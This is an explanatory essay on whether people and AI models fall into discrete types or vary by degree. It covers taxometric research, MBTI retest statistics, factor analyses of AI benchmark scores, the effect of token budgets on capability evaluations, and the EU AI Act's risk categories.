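Early taxometric studies of personality usually found types, but studies using the index rarely have. Nine of the first ten concluded that a type existed. By 2018 researchers had published 102 articles on personality, reporting 194 findings. Of the 92 findings made without the index, 60 supported a type, compared with 4 of the 102 findings made with it. Two of those four concerned sexual orientation, which few psychologists would call a personality trait. The other two concerned antisocial personality disorder and schizotypy,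 a vulnerability to schizophrenia proposed by Meehl, but most other studies that used the index on these two subjects did not support a type.

Meehl had invented the method to study schizotypy. Of the 33 findings made without the index, 29 supported his type, compared with only 1 of the 11 made with it. This difference alone shows that one of the two approaches is biased, but not which one. In the simulations, where researchers knew the true structure, the index did not favour either answer, which is the reason to think the older approach is the biased one.

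Haslam and colleagues looked for variables where most findings with the index supported a type and at least two separate research groups had found one. Six psychological variables qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Biological sex also qualified, which is reassuring because a method that missed such a familiar division would be hard to trust. The standard was not high, though. For most of the six, researchers had repeated the result only once, and for paedophilia, four findings supported a type and three did not.

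Whether a variable forms types may depend on its causes. Ruscio and Wang explain that a dimension can arise when many influences add up, while a type requires either a single decisive cause or a combination of causes that has an effect only past a threshold. Most of the surviving candidates for types involve a specific behaviour, such as drinking or gambling. Haslam and colleagues speculate that learning may turn a difference of degree into a difference of kind when a habit starts to reinforce itself.

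The method tests whether two classes or continuous variation fits the data better, so it is not designed to find three or four types at once. Ruscio and Wang recommend at least 300 cases, with the suspected type making up at least 50 cases and at least 10% of the sample. The two classes should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator, and the indicators should correlate at no more than 0.30 within a class. The method could therefore miss a type that is rare or that the indicators measure poorly.

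Haslam and colleagues doubt that missed types explain their results. If types had been missed because samples were too small, studies with larger samples should have found more of them, but their results slightly favoured dimensions. Mental disorders are also much more common in clinical samples than in community samples, yet the average index for disorders was almost the same in both (0.40 and 0.41, respectively).

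The choice of sample can cause the opposite error. A researcher who combines hospital patients with healthy students leaves out most of the people in between, which creates a gap that the population may not have. The index can't correct this, because the gap is in the data. Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of such mixed samples across the whole literature, but any particular mixed sample could still produce this error.

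### Four personality types in 1.5 million questionnaires

Types also seem to appear when researchers use computers to group similar people. In September 2018 a team led by Luis Amaral at Northwestern University announced four personality types, based on questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. The university's *Are you average, reserved, self-centered or a role model?* presented them as a challenge to "existing paradigms in psychology".

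The questionnaires measured the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each person's scores make a point in five-dimensional space. The team described how these points were distributed with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits the data with a sum of several bell-shaped distributions of different sizes and positions.

*On “New” Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019) reports that the usual statistical criteria suggested 13 clusters. Because clustering often produces false groups, the team compared each cluster with randomised data in which the five traits were unrelated. Only four clusters were denser than the randomised data predicted. Two of them appeared in all four of the team's data sets, and the other two appeared in three.

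"Role models" scored low on neuroticism and fairly high on most other traits. "Reserved" people were low on neuroticism and openness. "Self-centered" people were extraverted but low on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and "average" people were near the middle on every trait. Ones and Wiernik object that these groups overlap heavily. The centre of every cluster lies within one standard deviation of the population average on all five traits. Even role models and self-centered people, who sound like opposites, differ by only about 1.2 standard deviations in average conscientiousness.

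Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the four data sets in 2019. They found that only 42% of respondents belonged to any of the four types, according to *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues, 2020), a commentary with the same title as the original study. Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour* reports that Freudenstein's group urged practitioners to keep measuring personality on dimensions.

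Amaral's team answered in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019) that its findings remained valid, though it shared the concern about using the types too early to assess people. It also noted that the critics agreed the analysis had revealed "four meaningful types". The two sides were closer than this sounds. William Revelle, one of the original authors, spoke of "higher densities" of certain personalities and elsewhere of "lumps in the batter". A lump is a combination of traits that is more common than it would be if the traits were unrelated. For example, conscientious people also tend to be agreeable, and this alone makes some combinations more common than others without dividing people into kinds.

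Katahira and colleagues showed how the lumps could arise without any clusters. They generated artificial data on two traits from a skewed distribution with one peak, then applied the original team's procedure. The best-fitting model had seven components, and three of them passed the test for "meaningful" clusters. Only 45.5% of the artificial people belonged to one of the three, close to the 42% that Freudenstein's group had found in real data. The false clusters lay along the edge of the skewed distribution, where the model used extra bell shapes to match the outline. Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much skew had affected the real study, so they showed only that its types might be false.

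Their experiment illustrates a general weakness of mixture models. A sum of enough bell curves can approximate almost any smooth shape, including one with a single peak. If the data are not perfectly normal, the model will often fit better with two components than with one, whether or not there are two kinds of people. Larger samples can make the problem worse because smaller departures from normality become detectable, and each may justify another component.

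Simpler methods go wrong even with normally distributed data. The popular k-means method divides cases into as many clusters as the researcher chooses and places each case in the cluster with the nearest centre. With two clusters and normally distributed scores, it splits the cases at the average and puts the centres 0.80 standard deviations on either side. The clusters then explain 64% of the variance, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of two types, but splitting any normal distribution at its median gives the same figure.

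If the clusters were real types, different studies should at least agree on how many there are. *Personality types revisited*, a review of this research, describes large studies that found three, four or five. One research team found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. The number can also depend on which groups researchers find easy to interpret. In *Identifying HEXACO personality types*, a study of student misconduct based on six traits, the first analysis suggested three to six clusters, and the researchers chose five partly because the groups were interpretable.

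### Whether people keep their type

If a type is a lasting part of someone, they should get the same type when they retake the test. The best-known retests are of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. This questionnaire scores people on four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. It converts each score to one of two letters and combines the letters into one of 16 types, such as ESTJ or INFP. According to the publisher's *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009), "an individual inherently belongs to one of the 16 types".

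The letters are less stable than this suggests. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes David Pittenger, a critic of the indicator, who wrote that as many as half of people get a different type when retested after five weeks.

Such a figure may sound like proof of a badly made questionnaire, but it follows from splitting four ordinary scales. Suppose that scores on a scale are normally distributed, that the cut-off is at the median, and that scores from the first and second test have a correlation of *r*. Then:

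chance of the same class = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The formula uses an angle in radians and can be derived geometrically. With suitable axes, the possible pairs of scores form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from its centre. One straight line through the centre separates people above and below the median on the first test, and another does the same for the second test. The angle between the lines is arccos(*r*), and people change class if they fall in either of the two wedges with this angle. When *r* is 0.8, the angle is 36.9 degrees, so the two wedges take up 73.7 of the circle's 360 degrees and contain 20.5% of people. The other 79.5% stay in the same class.

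If the four scales are independent, the chance that all four letters stay the same is 0.795⁴, or about 0.40. About six in ten people would get a different type on retest, even though a retest correlation of 0.8 is fairly good for a personality scale. For 90% of people to get the same four letters, each scale would need a retest correlation of about 0.997.

Schaubhut and colleagues give retest correlations for two samples. In the first, 409 people took the questionnaire twice between 2004 and 2008, at intervals from less than a week to more than four years. The second, an earlier sample, had an interval of four weeks. The chances below come from putting those correlations into the formula.

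| Scale | Correlation, 2004–2008 | Chance of same letter | Correlation, four weeks | Chance of same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | 0.73 | 76% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Sensing–intuition | 0.70 | 75% | 0.97 | 92% |
| Thinking–feeling | 0.72 | 76% | 0.94 | 89% |
| Judging–perceiving | 0.67 | 73% | 0.95 | 90% |
| All four letters | | 31% | | 66% |

Even with the excellent correlations in the earlier sample, a third of people would change type within a month. The newer sample had a worse result, and the long intervals between its tests explain little of it. Among the 70 people in that sample who took the second test within three weeks, the correlations imply that only 36% would keep the same type.

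These percentages are approximate because the questionnaire does not cut its scales exactly at the median and the calculation assumes that the scales are independent. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, found that three of the four scales were independent in samples of high school and college students.

Schaubhut and colleagues defend the questionnaire by pointing out that its scales are about as reliable as those of other personality tests, and their figures support this. On a widely used Big Five questionnaire, for example, retest correlations after three months were between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of the instability comes from turning the scores into letters. With a correlation of 0.8, someone who first scores 0.1 standard deviations above the median has a 45% chance of switching letters, compared with 0.4% for someone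 two standard deviations above it.

Retests can also provide evidence about whether types exist. If each scale measured two real types of equal size, everyone within a type had the same true score, and the two true scores were six standard deviations of test error apart, the retest correlation would be 0.90. In that case, 99% of people would keep all four letters, because hardly anyone would score near a cut-off. Four continuous scales with the same correlation would give only 54% of people the same four letters. Continuous scales with a correlation of about 0.88 would produce Pittenger's figure of one half.

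McCrae and Costa compared the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator with a Big Five questionnaire in 468 adults (*Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, 1989). They found no support for distinct types and concluded that the indicator measures four relatively independent dimensions.

By contrast, the MBTI's publisher calls it a misconception that anyone can measure how strong a person's preferences are (*New Global MBTI Assessments Proves Reliability with Updated Statistics*, a PR Newswire announcement of a new edition). The same edition gives each person a "Probability Index", the likelihood of getting the same result on a retest. If the scale is continuous, this likelihood depends on how far the person's score is from the cut-off, so the index restores some of the information that the letters leave out.

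When a cut-off is far from the median, high overall agreement can hide unstable labels. With a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which puts 7% of people in the top class, and a retest correlation of 0.8, about 94% of people get the same label twice, mostly because they score well below the cut-off both times. Of those who reach the top class on the first test, only 52% reach it on the second. A diagnosis given to a small minority can therefore look stable across the population even when about half of the people who receive it would not receive it again on a retest.

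### A grade without types

Categories have also performed worse than continuous measures in clinical research. In 2011 Kristian Markon, Michael Chmielewski and Christopher Miller published two meta-analyses comparing yes-or-no measures of mental disorder with continuous ones, covering 58 studies and almost 60,000 participants. The continuous measures were 15% more reliable and 37% more valid, validity being how well a measure agrees with other things it should predict. On those figures, if a yes-or-no diagnosis had a correlation of 0.30 with some outcome, a severity score would have a correlation of 0.41.

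That loss is about the size Cohen's formula predicts. If undoing a split raises a correlation by 37%, the split had multiplied it by 0.73, which is the effect of splitting a normally distributed score into the top quarter and the rest. The result is also evidence against types. If the people with a disorder were all alike and clearly different from everyone else, a yes-or-no diagnosis would have predicted outcomes about as well as a severity score.

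Doctors still need categories to decide whom to treat and how intensively. The World Health Organization faced this problem when it revised the personality disorders section of its *International Classification of Diseases*. The tenth edition listed separate disorders, such as paranoid, schizoid and histrionic. The eleventh edition (ICD-11), in effect since 2022, replaced nearly all of them with a single diagnosis of personality disorder, which clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe according to how badly it affects the person's life and relationships.

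The clinician can then add any of five trait descriptions: negative affectivity (a tendency to feel distressing emotions), detachment, dissociality (disregard for others), disinhibition, and anankastia (rigid perfectionism). One of the old types partly remains as an optional "borderline pattern", which can help clinicians choose a treatment.

The severity grade in ICD-11 is a tier, and the traits form a rough profile. Clinicians can use the grade to guide decisions about care without implying that mild and moderate patients differ in kind. The traits describe how patients with the same grade differ, but some information is lost because clinicians record each trait only as prominent or not. Haslam and colleagues' results support dimensional diagnosis, but they also write that evidence about types should not be the only basis for choosing a classification.

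### From people to AI models

The retest formula does not depend on what researchers are measuring. If a company labels its models "above" or "below" the median on four independent capabilities, and each test has a retest correlation of 0.90, it should expect all four labels to stay the same on a retest only 54% of the time. The warning about high cut-offs matters more in practice, since the top safety tiers are meant for a few of the most capable models. To learn how stable such a tier is, a laboratory should retest the models in it and report how many stay there, because the overall rate of agreement would still be high even if half of them dropped out.

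The tests for types also work for AI models, but the sample needs care. Researchers who find clusters of models can generate artificial scores with the same skew and correlations but no types, then check whether the same analysis finds clusters in those as well. A sample that combined small models for phones with the largest commercial ones would have a gap in the middle, for the same reason that a sample of patients and students does. Ten versions of one original model are closer to one independent case than to ten, so a sample of 300 models may contain far fewer than the 300 independent cases that Ruscio and Wang recommend.

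Five in six findings about people failed to support a type, but this rate can't be used to estimate how often AI models form types, because the causes are different. Many small influences add up to make a person more or less anxious, whereas a developer can change a model in a single step. For example, giving a model control of a computer lets it carry out attacks that it could previously only describe. If developers gave this control to some models and not to others, they could create two distinct classes, even if the models' underlying skill varied smoothly.

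## Statistical studies of AI models' test scores

Whether AI models fall into types is a question about their test results, but researchers have mostly studied a related one, how many separate abilities are needed to explain models' scores on different tests. If one ability explained nearly all the differences in scores, a single number could describe a model and a single cut-off could define a tier. Otherwise, describing a model would take a profile of its levels on several abilities.

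### How many abilities explain the scores

The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding and law, one underlying ability might account for all three. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between test scores, and it allows for measurement error in each test. Principal component analysis is a simpler method that does not allow for error. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

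How much the first component captures depends on how closely the tests agree. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*:

share of variance = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

Four unrelated tests give a share of 25%, and four tests that all correlate 0.90 give 92.5%.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors were only moderately correlated, and a change to a model could improve one while worsening another. For example, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. However, with so few models, the three factors fit the data poorly, scoring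 0.70 on a standard index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Later studies report different numbers of factors. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, summarised models' test scores with three components, the first of which was a general average of all the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor, as does Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five factors for a much larger set of freely downloadable models.

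| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 77 | 7 | Three components, 97% of variance (about 80% in the first) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance the tests share |

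Some of the disagreement comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models makes tests look more closely related. Suppose that two skills are unrelated among models from the same year, but that the average model from a later year is three standard deviations better at both. If half the sample comes from each year, the two skills will have a correlation of 0.69. Epoch AI reports a similar median rank correlation, 0.73, between pairs of real benchmarks. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for a single ability, although this doesn't prove that age explains it.

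Krakauer reduced the problem by splitting the models into periods and analysing the same four tests in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following half-year, and 64% from September 2024, when "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a question at length before they answer. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it can't establish a second factor.

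The scale used for the scores also affects whether an analysis of the same 4,395 models finds one dominant ability or two. Kearns suspected that the largest factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, which accounted for 47% of its variation. Kearns then converted the scores to a scale that allows for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped way scores rise with size, and added each model's size to the analysis. This produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, in place of the dominant one. Kearns presents this as a benefit of accounting for size, but an analysis of the converted scores without model size gave nearly the same result (41% and 37%), so the conversion seems to have made most of the difference.

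Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all the models have or all of them lack, because it works only from differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, gives this as a reason why results change from one generation of models to the next. A dangerous skill could therefore disappear from the analysis once every leading model has it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a general factor would mean if it is real. The first component captured about half the variance in its benchmark data, and a second was borderline significant. Models high on the second component were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The general component could reflect a single deep ability that drives all the scores, or it could arise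 because developers work on many unrelated skills at once to meet customer demand. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark results, but they have different consequences for safety. Under the second, a developer could greatly improve a model's hacking without changing its general score much. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding.

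### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single ability from the start. Its method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks:

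expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the study's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

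Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works despite the gaps because a model tested on both an easy old benchmark and a hard new one makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles. The published index rescales the results and now draws on 41 benchmarks.

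On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single fitted capability number for each model explained 81% of the variation on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model, and that the number depends on the choice of tests. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

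The index is too imprecise to support a sharp cut-off. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with most scores. In its list of models up to December 2025, a cut-off at 145 falls within the intervals of 15 models from seven developers, and only eight models are clearly above it. A model's position also depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, so a law that used a score of 145 would need to specify the version of the index.

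### Scales with fixed meanings

The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities first and then measures each model against them. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. They cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and complications such as the volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with descriptions and example questions for every level.

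The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and checked a sample of its ratings against ratings agreed on by five people. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other demands from distorting the result, they counted a question at a given level only if its other demands were no higher than that level.

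The resulting profile can explain scores that would otherwise look contradictory. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although the creators of all three benchmarks describe them as tests of reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning were 4.5 and 4.3, respectively. A typical GSM8K question requires only levels 2 and 1, while OlymMATH Hard often requires 4 or 5. GPQA requires lower levels of reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. The model's average score alone would not show which kind of difficulty had lowered its results.

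Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the predictor by how likely it was to rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. In the study's 2025 preprint, the average score was 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks. A benchmark average alone scores 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

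These results support describing models on several dimensions, but they don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. Some of the abilities tend to be needed together, and the preprint reports that the six most useful scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Few of the questions were at the highest levels, and the 15 models are now old. Fixed scales still have an advantage for regulation, because a model's profile stays the same when other developers release new models.

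### Signs of types among models

None of these researchers ran a taxometric test of the kind psychologists use, or a latent-class analysis, which estimates hidden groups from patterns of scores. Factor analysis and the Epoch index both assume that abilities vary by degree, so neither can confirm that they do.

A simple check for types is to look for gaps between models' scores. Among the models above 120 in Epoch AI's list, the largest gap between neighbours is 2.6 points, between Llama 3.1-70B and an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The confidence intervals of those two models are each more than 13 points wide, so the gap could easily be due to measurement error. The lack of a clear gap is only weak evidence against types, because overlapping groups may not leave one. An average of many benchmarks could also hide a division in one skill.

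Reasoning models are the most plausible candidate for a type. In the preprint, they kept succeeding at high levels of demand on two scales, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's thoughts, while other models generally levelled off at around level 4. The result for understanding other people's thoughts rests on only about 300 questions. Reasoning models also set every new record on the Epoch index between October 2024 and the end of the study by Ho and colleagues. Their developers trained them differently from earlier models, which gives the division a known cause. But users can now often choose how long a model reasons, and a model that reasons only briefly may have more in common with the older kind. Reasoning models may therefore form a type based on their training, even if their performance varies by degree.

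A proper test would need many independent models, but most models are closely related to others. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models, but they had only 64 distinct architectures, or about 72 models per architecture. Suppose the groups are equal in size and two models with the same architecture have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average, the whole list is then worth about 126 independent models:

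4,576 ÷ (1 + 70.5 × 0.5) ≈ 126

That is fewer than half the 300 cases recommended for a taxometric study. A cluster in such data could be just a popular model and its many descendants. Researchers could test for this by removing one model family at a time and checking whether the cluster remains.

### Whether safety follows capability

A general capability score would be more useful to regulators if more capable models were also reliably safer, or reliably more dangerous. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated such a score from ordinary benchmarks and correlated it with the results of safety tests. Many of the correlations were high. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, for example, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also scored higher on a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, where a higher score means greater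 danger. Ren and colleagues worried about "safetywashing", in which developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Burnell and colleagues found a similar result in their earlier factor study. TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, were both more strongly associated with the reasoning factor than two mathematics tests were. A model may therefore do well on TruthfulQA and BBQ because it is good at working out the expected answer.

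Other safety properties depend much less on capability, and a property's group can change with how researchers measure it. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which also depends on how many answers are correct, improved strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone had little relationship with capability.

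Strong models can differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

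If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, one with a rate of 59% will give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and one with a rate of 4% will give one or two. A score that counts only correct answers would rank them equally. The comparison between the four models isn't perfectly even, because Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, which may affect how readily they guess. Even so, their rates differ too much for general capability to be a good guide to this risk, so a safety profile needs to report guessing separately.

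### The dispute over sudden abilities

Types could also arise over time, if models gained some abilities suddenly rather than gradually. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. On some tests, scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring methods often create the apparent jumps in models' abilities. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with an independent probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. At 0.99 it is 90%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though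 the skill improves gradually. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a similarly strict rule.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that the strict score is often the one people care about. A nearly correct answer is no use to someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23. The same applies to some dangers. If a cyberattack succeeds only when all ten of its steps succeed, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% really does raise the chance of a successful attack from 3% to 35%. Both the ability to do each step and the risk increase by degree, but the risk grows much faster.

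Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation accounts for many reported jumps, but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models of different sizes during training. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve, even when the researchers used measures that give credit for partial progress.

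A sudden gain may still be predictable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the scores of weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would do, and according to Kearns, this worked for some of the abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. A regulator could use such forecasts to schedule tests before scores start to rise steeply. Without them, it might see one model score far below a cut-off and the next far above it, with no borderline case as a warning.

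Progress across the whole field can speed up without a jump. Ho and colleagues found that the best capability score rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their method is prone to false alarms, reporting an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. But growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024. Faster progress brings models to a cut-off sooner but does not separate them into two groups.

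### The effect of the test budget

A model's result also depends on how much computation testers allow. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of them. A higher limit lets a model work longer, correct its mistakes or make several attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, the number OpenAI allows in its Cyber Range test.

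*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the length of a task, in hours of work for a skilled person, with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to complete it. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens in both sets, by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 for each doubling in length, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a tester can wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill to complete them.

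AISI then used only the cybersecurity tasks to measure how the token budget affects a model's apparent ability, estimating the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so estimated progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

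Models completed some tasks only with large token budgets. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. That task is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit.

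Suppose a regulator puts every model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks into a high-risk class. A leading model would fall outside the class if tested with 2.5 million tokens, which gives a result of 2 hours, but inside it if tested with 50 million, which gives 14 hours. Repeating the smaller test would not reveal this discrepancy. Two developers could also put equally capable models into different classes by choosing different token budgets.

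AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how performance changes with the budget, and checking whether it has levelled off. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Regulators who need a single class could fix the budget in the definition, for example "completes eight-hour tasks with 50 million tokens", and base the number of tokens on what a serious attacker could afford. They would have to revise that number as prices fall, because a model that was too expensive to misuse at release could become affordable a year later, and its original class would then understate the risk.

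## The EU AI Act's risk categories for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use, so test scores hardly matter and two products built on the same model can be subject to very different duties. A company can usually find its system's class without estimating how likely or severe a harm would be, because legislators judged the risks of whole kinds of use in advance and wrote the results into lists.

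### How a system gets its class

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A payroll program that follows fixed formulas would normally fall outside it.

Some practices are illegal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
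- social scoring
- certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- the generation of non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

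Several bans have exceptions. Employers may use AI to infer workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons, for example.

An AI system that is not banned can still be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that class. The product route covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a surgical robot, but only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

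The other route is Annex III, which lists 25 uses in eight areas. Cabral reproduces the whole list in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*.

| Area | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
| Education | 4 | Deciding who gets a university place |
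| Employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | 4 | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Helping a judge interpret the law |

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends in many cases on the exact wording of the Act's list. The list covers systems that score a person's creditworthiness but not those that score only companies, even if a wrong score could ruin a company and put its staff out of work.

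Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is in Annex III. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
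- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to the product route.

Lawyers disagree about whether the four conditions are the only grounds for an exemption. The European Commission says they are, and wants them read narrowly, with no separate assessment of how risky the system is. Gil Gasiola's 2025 legal analysis, *Rebuilding the pyramid*, treats them as examples, so a provider could offer other reasons why its system poses no significant risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the disagreement.

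An Annex III system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

Transparency duties apply separately from these risk categories. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark AI-generated images, audio and video as such. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

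### A chatbot that screens job applicants

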